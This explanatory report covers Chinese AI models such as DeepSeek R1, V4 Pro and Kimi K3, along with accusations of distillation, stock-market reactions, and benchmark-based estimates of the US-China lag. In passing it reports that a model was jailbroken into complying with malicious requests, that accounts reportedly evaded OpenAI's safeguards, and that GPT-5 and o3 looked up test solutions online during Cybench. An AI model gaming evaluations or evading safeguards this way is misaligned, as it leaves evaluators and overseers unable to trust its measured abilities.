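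A finished model's weights are billions of numbers with no record of the text used to train it, but its behaviour offers outsiders some clues. Early DeepSeek models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were, and CSIS considered the evidence of distillation quite strong. But the web is full of text copied from ChatGPT, and a model trained on it may pick up the name. Denain and Wu put little weight on the same kind of evidence against Z.ai, whose GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude.

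DeepSeek has not published its training data, which could settle the matter. The remaining evidence is in the records of the company whose model was allegedly copied. These can show that certain accounts asked many questions designed to draw out the model's reasoning, which is much better evidence than a model's choice of words. But the company still has to work out who was behind the accounts, since copiers can use false names, and it can't see whether the answers were used in training or how much they helped. It is also usually a competitor of the accused, with commercial reasons to keep most of its records private.

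Researchers can also try to build a similar model without copying. If they succeed, this shows that the accused company didn't need to copy, but it doesn't rule out that the company did. The company can deny the charge, and the exact wording of its denial matters.

### The accusations

On 29 January 2025 OpenAI told The New York Times that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models. By April the House committee considered it highly likely that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy leading American models. It said DeepSeek's staff had hidden behind aliases, dozens of accounts and a network of international banking channels. Unnamed industry leaders had told the committee they had "high confidence" in this.

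OpenAI also wrote to the committee under its own name, and its letter is one of the few documents in the case. The company said that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. This would have mattered because OpenAI showed o1 users only the final answers, partly to make copying harder. It also said that R1's phrasing and reasoning resembled its own models', and that DeepSeek had used OpenAI models to grade answers and filter training data.

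DeepSeek replied in September 2025, in its exchanges with the scientists who reviewed its paper for Nature, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. It accepted that V3, the base model, had probably taken in AI-written text from the web. This answers only part of OpenAI's charge, because a company can use another's model to grade answers without copying any reasoning. The two companies' accounts of the grading conflict, as DeepSeek wrote in its paper that V3 had judged the answers that a simple program couldn't check.

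Two outside researchers found the reply fairly convincing. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who had reviewed the paper, could not be certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University thought the reply was as convincing as any publication could make it. Their comments concern R1's reasoning and don't settle OpenAI's claims about its accounts.

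The accusations later spread to other Chinese companies. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot AI had. The figure came from Anthropic's own records, and only Anthropic could check it. The White House accused Moonshot of distillation over Kimi K3, which had come close to the best American models in July 2026. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, publicly accused Chinese developers.

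A statement from three named agencies is stronger evidence than the anonymous officials' claims about DeepSeek's chips, and the agencies have access to information that outsiders don't. But the American government was competing with China in AI, and a statement that copying took place does not show how much of a model's ability came from it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Taboga. Moonshot would have needed a great deal of its own computing and engineering to train a model of that size, whatever it copied.

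### What copying does to an estimate

An assessor who only wants to know what a rival's model can do today can mostly ignore distillation, because users and attackers can still use a copied skill. But distillation matters for forecasting. Suppose two foreign companies release models with the same test scores, both matching the best American model from six months earlier. One company made its own discoveries, and the other trained on the American model's answers. If American companies blocked access to their models, only the second company would slow down, and an analyst who had projected both companies' progress forward would be wrong about the second.

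Copying also distorts cost comparisons, because the cost of a distilled model doesn't include what the leader spent developing the copied abilities. The follower therefore looks more efficient than it would be alone. CSIS compared the worst case to a drug industry without patents, in which one company pays for the research and others make the product for a small fraction of the price. Distillation may also explain part of the fall in costs. Epoch AI suggested that most of the recent efficiency gains might come from better data rather than cleverer algorithms, and a stronger model's outputs are one source of better data.

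Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in company accounts. A company that learns from the leader can skip many experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its research computing on final training runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6%, against OpenAI's 9.6%, fits this pattern and is consistent with Anthropic's accusation. Z.ai's 12.3% does not clearly fit, and Denain and Wu considered the evidence inconclusive. Even a clear result would not have shown that distillation was the cause, because followers also learn from published papers, rumours and knowing that something is possible.

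DeepSeek probably gained in several of these ways. CSIS cites a report in The Information that Liang visited San Francisco in mid-2024 and met researchers he knew, including some from OpenAI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought DeepSeek would have learned from such conversations which approaches to avoid, and that this was how it had reproduced o1 with little computing. A ban on distillation would not have stopped these conversations, and no one outside the company can say how much R1 depended on them.

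## How investors read DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Investors sold Nvidia shares before anyone had established what DeepSeek had spent or copied. On Monday 27 January 2025 the share price fell from $142.62 to $118.51, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American stock-market history. A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore put the previous record at $279 billion, set by Nvidia in September 2024. AI shares fell again in July 2026 when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, but this time other Chinese developers lost the most.

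### From a cheap model to fewer chips

Nvidia's share price depends on how many chips investors expect it to sell over many years. Until R1, the case for owning AI suppliers was that more spending led to better models, as the equity analyst Javier Correonero put it in Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption*. R1 seemed to break that link, and the sellers' reasoning went roughly like this:

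1. R1 is about as good as the best American models.
2. DeepSeek trained it, and runs it, with far less computing power than its American rivals use.
3. Other developers can do the same, because DeepSeek has published its methods.
4. Developers will therefore buy less computing power than they had planned.
5. Nvidia will sell fewer chips than its share price assumed.

The claim about R1's quality was sound for mathematics and science, where it roughly matched OpenAI's o1. The claim about cost was half true, because DeepSeek's savings were real but the famous $5.6 million paid for a single training run. Other teams did reproduce some of the methods. The weak step was the assumption that developers who needed less computing for each model would buy less of it in total:

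total computing = computing per task × number of tasks

If better methods cut the computing needed per task to a tenth, total computing falls only if the number of tasks grows less than tenfold. Investors could not have learned from DeepSeek's papers how much that number would grow. When greater efficiency raises total use, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian economist who noticed that better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

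Some people raised this objection at once, though they had a stake in it. Dario Amodei argued that week that AI companies would spend any savings on training better models. Nvidia called R1 "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Test-time scaling means getting better answers by using more computing while the model works on a question, so in Nvidia's view R1 was a reason to buy more chips.

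Investors at least reacted consistently, treating R1 as bad news for companies that sell computing power and good news for companies that use it. In Europe the chip-equipment makers ASML, BE Semiconductor and ASM fell by between 7% and 12%, while Apple and Meta rose in New York, according to Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout*. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American companies that stood to use generative AI heavily gained 1.2% more than those that did not, after adjusting for overall market movement. The gap was wider among companies that were short of money or had confidential information to protect, which benefit most from a free model they can run on their own machines.

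### A week between the release and the fall

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, and the cost figure for V3 had been public since late December. American markets then traded for four days before Nvidia's shares fell. If share prices reflected public information promptly, as finance theory often assumes, they should have fallen sooner. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1 twice in its calendar of model launches, once for the release and once for its "market recognition" a week later.

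Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, says investors reacted late to R1 because outside analyses and figures on its popularity took time to circulate. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American App Store.

Social media posts show a similar delay. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, counted posts about DeepSeek by members of 17 Bluesky communities. Groups close to AI, including AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers, posted slightly more soon after 20 January. Groups further from the subject posted almost nothing until the 27th. In ten of the eleven groups with enough data, the number of people who had posted in the past 24 hours peaked around midday on the 28th, after Nvidia had already fallen, so the fall was probably one cause of the attention as well as a result of it.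 Bluesky users are not a sample of investors, but the order in which the groups noticed fits the evidence that specialists were following DeepSeek long before Washington was.

As the first section defines the term, most investors overlooked R1 for a week and DeepSeek for much longer. Equity analysts have less excuse than the public because reading technical papers is part of their job. Angelo Calvello, an investment consultant, pointed out in Institutional Investor (2025) that DeepSeek had published more than ten papers before January 2025, and that Bloomberg and the Financial Times had carried praise for its models in mid-2024. He thought investors had assumed that America's lead was safe, that whoever had the most money would stay ahead, and that export controls would hold China back.

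This makes share prices a poor warning signal. Nvidia's share price did not react to R1 before its release or for several days afterwards, when anyone could already download and test the model. It moved only once many investors had noticed DeepSeek, months after an attentive reader could have. An official watching the price could not have told what had changed, because the price combines investors' opinions of the model's quality, its cost and future demand for chips. Investors reacted to Kimi K3 within a day, so they had evidently started watching Chinese releases, but this was still after the model was out.

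### Two falls of the same size

Taboga compared the two episodes in October 2026. For each share or index, he calculated the percentage change between the closing prices on the first and last days of a chosen window. The first window, 24–27 January 2025, ran from a Friday to a Monday and so covers one day of trading. The second, 15–17 July 2026, covers two days of trading, and K3 came out on the first of them. He did not adjust the results for how prices might have moved without the new models.

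| | 24–27 January 2025 (R1) | 15–17 July 2026 (K3) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) | No figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |

The overall American market fell by the same amount both times, but the losses fell on different companies. Taboga argues that investors learned something about the cost of making AI from R1, whereas K3 showed them that one more company could sell a model close to the frontier. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, against $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and running the same set of tests cost 3.4 times as much on K3. The analyst Max Weinbach said in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting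 Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) that running K3 well took Nvidia systems costing $4 million to $6 million per rack. Investors who followed the reasoning of January 2025 therefore had no reason to expect K3 to reduce chip sales.

Zhipu had more to lose because its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Goldman Sachs thought investors were worried about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese developer could stay ahead, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent also publish open-weight models, but they earn most of their money elsewhere, and their shares hardly fell.

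Taboga warns against reading the figures as the effect of either model. He chose the windows after seeing when commentators thought prices had moved, and he calls their exact boundaries somewhat arbitrary. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows, and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He does not treat the falls as upper limits on the models' effects, since other news may have pushed prices up as well as down.

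News reports from July 2026 describe much else that could have moved share prices. *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (Towfighi and Isidore, 2026) reports that the memory-chip maker Micron had already lost more than 30% since its record high in late June, and that oil had risen back above $85 a barrel. Alphabet fell 4% on the Thursday after reports that it was delaying a flagship AI model, so more than half of its loss in the table may have been unrelated to Moonshot. TSMC fell 7% on the Friday although it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, and Fortune (2026) noted that investors had been selling chip shares before K3's debut. Nevertheless, one headline that Taboga cites attributes a $3.3 trillion loss in chip stocks to K3.

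The contrast between the two episodes has another weakness. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt them as badly as K3 did. Less than four weeks before K3 appeared, Zhipu's shares had also jumped by as much as 40%, which gave them further to fall. The evidence on chipmakers is firmer because their shares traded in both periods, and those shares fell less in 2026 even though investors were already selling them.

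### What happened to chip sales

Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year before, of which data centres accounted for $107.6 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) adds that Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, which suggests it did not expect customers to need fewer chips.

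People also used far more AI. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Taboga estimates that it handled 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release and 58 trillion in a week of July 2026, about 109 times as many. Total computing on that site would have fallen only if computing per token had dropped more than a hundredfold. Traffic to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, but their share fell from 64% to 23%. Almost all of that drop came in 2026, since their share was still 62% a year after R1.

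OpenRouter's figures exaggerate the general trend, because they include the growth of the site itself and because its customers can switch models more easily than most. Tasks also take more tokens than they used to, because reasoning models use many tokens on each answer and AI agents call a model many times to finish one job. R1's success helped to spread reasoning models, which use more computing per answer. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of K3's release because it could not meet the demand.

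This doesn't prove that R1 raised chip sales, because we can't know what sales would have been in 2025 without it. But the investors who sold chip stocks had expected sales to disappoint, and sales grew a great deal.

Nvidia's share price is a worse test of that expectation. American shares recovered quickly after January 2025, and at some point in the year to December 2026 Nvidia reached $243.37, 71% above its price before the fall. But on 4 December 2026 it closed at $138.81, slightly below that earlier price, according to International Business Times' *Will Nvidia Stock Keep Falling or Rebound Soon?*. The two prices are comparable because Nvidia has about as many shares as it had in January 2025. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) gave a market value of $3.30 trillion at $136.81 a share on 4 December, which implies 24.1 billion shares.

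Nvidia's share price is a poor test of whether the investors who sold in January 2025 were right. By that test they were wrong when the price recovered and right now that it has fallen again, but the latest fall does not make them right, because it had other causes. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned and returned within a fortnight, the company had missed the deadline for its quarterly accounts while it reviewed shipments of controlled products, and investors doubted that OpenAI would meet its revenue targets. The doubts about OpenAI did concern future demand for chips, but investors feared that customers would run out of money, whereas in January 2025 they feared that customers would need fewer chips.

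### Whether the fall was a mistake

Investors were roughly right about R1's capability once they noticed it, but many misread its cost. They were most wrong about its consequences, which was a different kind of error because no document could have shown them how much AI people would buy at a lower price.

A price fall that later reverses is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose investors on 27 January thought there was some chance that cheap models would halve the long-run value of Nvidia, and otherwise expected no change:

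expected fall = chance of the bad outcome × 50%

A fall of 16.9% corresponds to a chance of about one in three. An investor who held that belief would see the price recover two times out of three, and would still have been right to sell at the time. Much was uncertain that week. In early February, Mercer and colleagues, who had read the papers, thought it difficult to reach reliable conclusions about the technology DeepSeek had used or the true cost of training.

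Wall Street analysts called the selloff overdone the next day, according to *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025). They were right about chip sales, but one correct call is weak evidence of good judgement, and many of them work for banks that earn fees from the companies they cover.

The defence explains the size of the fall better than its timing. Investors who saw a one-in-three chance of disaster on 27 January had the same reasons to see it on the 21st, and most of the same reasons in late December, when DeepSeek published V3's cost. The main news in between was that Americans were downloading the app in large numbers. That mattered for OpenAI, which now had a popular rival, but it wasn't evidence that the app needed fewer chips, and serving millions of new users would, if anything, take more.

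## Benchmark scores: developers' claims and government tests

Investors got R1's quality roughly right in January 2025 partly because DeepSeek had published its benchmark scores. On the day a model comes out, most of the scores outsiders see come from its developer. The US government began publishing its own tests of Chinese models in September 2025, and the results were less flattering than the developers' own. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro, whose published scores roughly matched those of American models about two months old. In CAISI's tests (2026), it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

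This doesn't mean that DeepSeek invented its scores. CAISI repeated one of the tests and got the same result.

### How an honest score can mislead

Developers choose which tests to report. Handy AI's newsletter article *Model Drop* collected DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro, which beat all its rivals on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 93.5%. DeepSeek also reported a poor result, 57.9% on a test of factual recall where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%. But it left out the three tests on which CAISI found V4 Pro furthest behind. DeepSeek could not have run one of them, PortBench, because CAISI wrote the tasks and keeps them private. Developers also tend to improve the skills they measure during training, so the tests in a launch report are likely to show a model at its best.

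Another cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark tasks or answers. This can happen by accident, because people post benchmark questions and discuss the answers on the web. A model that has read them may remember a solution instead of working it out. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, including web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Practising on similar questions has a milder effect. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, Gregory Allen of CSIS compared it to college entrance examinations, which partly measure how well a student has prepared for that kind of test.

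A model can also look up an answer during the test. CAISI read the records of models attempting Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet three times and OpenAI's o3 once. It found no such case among the DeepSeek models, so in this case the lookups favored the American models.

Testers usually try to stop developers from training on a benchmark's tasks by keeping them private, which is called a held-out benchmark. These tasks rarely stay completely private. To test a closed model, a tester has to send the questions to the company's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its test set for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, "semi-private" because a few outsiders may have seen the tasks.

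Scores also depend on how much effort a reasoning model spends on an answer, which users can set. According to *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an online summary of DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro scored 9.2% on a set of very hard mathematics problems with reasoning switched off and 90.2% at maximum effort. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the same change raised its score only from 82.9% to 87.5%. A comparison between one model at maximum effort and another at a lower setting may therefore reflect the difference in settings more than any difference between the models.

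Testers have to decide how much work to allow as well. When a model acts as an agent, running programs and reading the results, it rereads its earlier work at each step. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula the agency uses to limit this:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

On the harder agent tests the limit was 1 million weighted tokens. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and read 20 million, all but 1 million of them rereads, would have used 930,000 weighted tokens. A model that needs more steps may run out of tokens before finishing a task it could have solved with a larger budget. The wording of the prompt can also change a result. Z.ai recommended a prompt that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics.

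These choices usually favour the developer who makes them. SPAR (2026) compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models and tests. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, and the gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. The bias should therefore partly cancel out in a comparison of two companies' own scores, but not when one score comes from a developer and the other from an independent tester.

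### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI's first published comparison covered three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 public and private benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every test. DeepSeek usually has an advantage in price, but one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average over the 13 performance tests.

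The remaining tests covered security and political content. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters to anyone considering the model, but it is not evidence of how far behind DeepSeek was.

The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1. Scores that CAISI published in December 2025 show that the size of the lead differed greatly between the two fields. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the problems and V3.1 solved 54.8%, so Opus 4 solved 22% more, a lead of 12 percentage points. On Cybench, a hacking test, GPT-5 solved 84% more tasks than V3.1.

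CAISI published the December scores in its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 6 November. All figures below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| CVE-Bench | Attacks on known software flaws | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
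| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics competition | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |

CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The results in the table are more uneven. K2 Thinking gained 14 points on one hacking test and nothing on the other, and it beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. Some tests give an assessor little information. On MMLU-Pro, in the last row, R1 trailed GPT-5 by just 2.3 points, although GPT-5 solved more than four times as many Cybench exercises.

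### V4 Pro on nine tests

CAISI published its assessment of V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, about a week after the model's release. The assessment used nine benchmarks covering five subjects. CAISI had private tasks for two of the benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a working program in a different programming language.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
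|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting programs | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
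| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | All subjects | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI again found that DeepSeek had made the best Chinese model it had tested. This time the model, V4 Pro, was also cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI could compare costs.

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and lost by one point on a fifth. CAISI's table therefore gives some support to DeepSeek's view that the two models were about equally good. Most of the difference between their combined scores comes from the tests of hacking, rewriting programs and solving puzzles.

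### Putting different tests on one scale

CAISI calculates the combined score with a method called item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

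CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit a record of which models solved which tasks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises towards 100% for easier tasks and falls towards zero for harder ones. This method can place models on the same scale even if they didn't all take the same tests. The fit for V4 Pro used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, and divided that weight equally among the subject's benchmarks.

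CAISI reports ability in points, and a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving any given task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800:

1. The difference is 460 points.
2. The ratio of their odds is 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14.
3. For a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, V4 Pro's odds are 4 ÷ 14, or about 0.28.
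4. Odds of 0.28 mean a chance of 0.28 ÷ 1.28, or about 22%.

CAISI gave each score a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores is probably 420 to 500 points, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 11 to 18. The margin of error accounts for chance in the results but not for the choice of tests, which could matter much more.

Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index in a similar way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method uses a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of its results on individual tasks, and includes scores that others obtained under varying conditions. It therefore covers many more tests than CAISI's method but controls them less tightly.

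Both methods assume that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they made the assumption for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a test that involved images, which suggests that companies train for different strengths. V4 Pro's results don't fit the assumption either. If a single ability determined every result, Opus 4.6, with 999 points, should have beaten V4 Pro on all nine tests, but it did not.

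### From points to months

A score gap turns into a lag when the assessor knows how fast the leader is improving:

lag in months = gap in points ÷ points the leader gains per month

CAISI plots frontier models by release date, fits a straight line for each country, and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines. American models took about eight months to go from V4 Pro's level to GPT-5.5's, gaining roughly 58 points a month. At that rate, trailing by another 100 points would put a rival almost two months further behind.

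Another method looks for the earliest leading model with the same score instead of using the trend. Using Artificial Analysis's index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) puts GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same score in March. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of two newer Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

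The two methods can disagree even when they use the same index. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points would take almost seven months. One possible reason for the difference is that progress comes in jumps. Suppose an American company releases a model that scores 150 in January and another that scores 158 in April, and a Chinese company reaches 150 in May. The Chinese company is then 8 points behind but only four months late.

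Both methods are backward-looking. An official may care more about how long a rival will take to reach today's frontier, which depends on how fast the rival is improving. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* gives approximate values from CAISI's chart, in which Chinese models rose from about 150 points in January 2025 to 800 in April 2026, or 43 points a month. At that pace, they would need nearly 11 months to match GPT-5.5, three months longer than the backward-looking lag.

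### Estimates of the lag since 2025

In August 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the best-known early estimate of the US lead in AI. He told Fox News that he thought the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead" in models and much further ahead in chips, but he did not name a test to support the estimate.

DeepSeek gave the same range for itself eight months later. Its engineers wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison, that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 at maximum effort but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of about three to six months. That was longer than the lag of about two months that CAISI inferred from DeepSeek's own table of scores. Some specialists still thought DeepSeek's estimate was too generous. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap felt larger, and CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations) thought the estimate was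 broadly consistent with a lead of about seven months and saw no evidence that Chinese companies were closing the gap.

The estimates also cover different groups of models. Epoch AI's seven months is an average for Chinese models, while its three and four months are for open-weight models from any country. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) described the change from three months to four as a slight widening. UK AISI's estimate was also for open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the state-owned China Daily quoted a much smaller figure from Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*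 cited the most recent estimate, from an Epoch AI report, in late November 2026.

| Date | Estimate by | Compared with the best American or closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Sacks | Chinese models | 3–6 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | 3 months on average |
| About January 2026 | Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
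| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 3–6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Chinese models | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| By July 2026 | UK AISI | Open models | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
| October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin | Chinese models | 2–3 months |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |

Assessors also disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. According to *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), CAISI found in May that it was growing. UK AISI found that it had shrunk since early 2025. SemiAnalysis found that open models took half as long to catch up in each new generation, but it measured the time from the first closed model of a generation, whereas CAISI compares the best models available at any date. SPAR found that the size of the gap could vary almost fivefold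 depending on the measure.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the best Chinese open-weight models overtook the best American ones in late 2024 and have led since. The claim that China is eight months behind may also be accurate, because that comparison includes closed models.

### Why 3% and eight months can describe the same models

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. China Daily called the 3% gap the lowest on record. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores behind the figure. On the benchmark LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, so several other models also scored slightly above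 it.

Scores near the top of a test are bound to be close, as CAISI's formula shows. The table below applies the 14-fold ratio between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro to tasks of different difficulty:

| Kind of task | GPT-5.5 solves | V4 Pro solves | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 99.8% | 97.2% | 2.6 |
| Easy | 99% | 88% | 11 |
| Medium | 80% | 22% | 58 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.8% | 9 |

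The two models are equally far apart in ability in every row. On the very easy tasks their scores are almost the same, although V4 Pro fails 14 times as often. On a benchmark with equal numbers of all four kinds of task, they would score 72% and 52%. Most benchmarks mix tasks that both models can solve with others that neither can, so no test in CAISI's table shows a gap as large as the worked example.

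CAISI ran nine tests of V4 Pro and reported an eight-month gap. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on three of the tests and by 0 to 7 points on the other six. Anyone who had run only those six would have reported an average gap of about 4 points.

In 2025, Stanford's AI Index reported that the American lead over Chinese models on MMLU, an older and easier test than MMLU-Pro, had fallen from 17.5 points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. Fox Business, which published these figures, mistakenly described the first as how often American models did better. The lead on MMMU, a test that includes images, fell only from 13.5 points to 8.1. Chinese models had caught up on the knowledge MMLU covers, but the 0.3-point gap is little evidence of how they compared on harder tasks, where the leaders still had room to pull ahead.

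Percentage gaps between combined scores also depend on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. V4 Pro's 800 is 37% lower than GPT-5.5's 1260, but adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 20% without changing the odds of solving any task. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28% only weeks after Bloomberg's 3%. In the meantime, Anthropic had released a new model and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt the Chinese models. Neither percentage can be converted into a lead in months without knowing how quickly scores on that test rise.

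A gap measured in months is easier to understand, but the same number of months covers a larger difference in ability when the leader is improving faster. Lambert (2026) objected in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that any single figure hides which abilities the weaker models lack. V4 Pro's average lag of eight months would mislead both a mathematician, who would hardly notice a difference, and a security official, because the gap in hacking was much wider.

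### Objections to CAISI's tests

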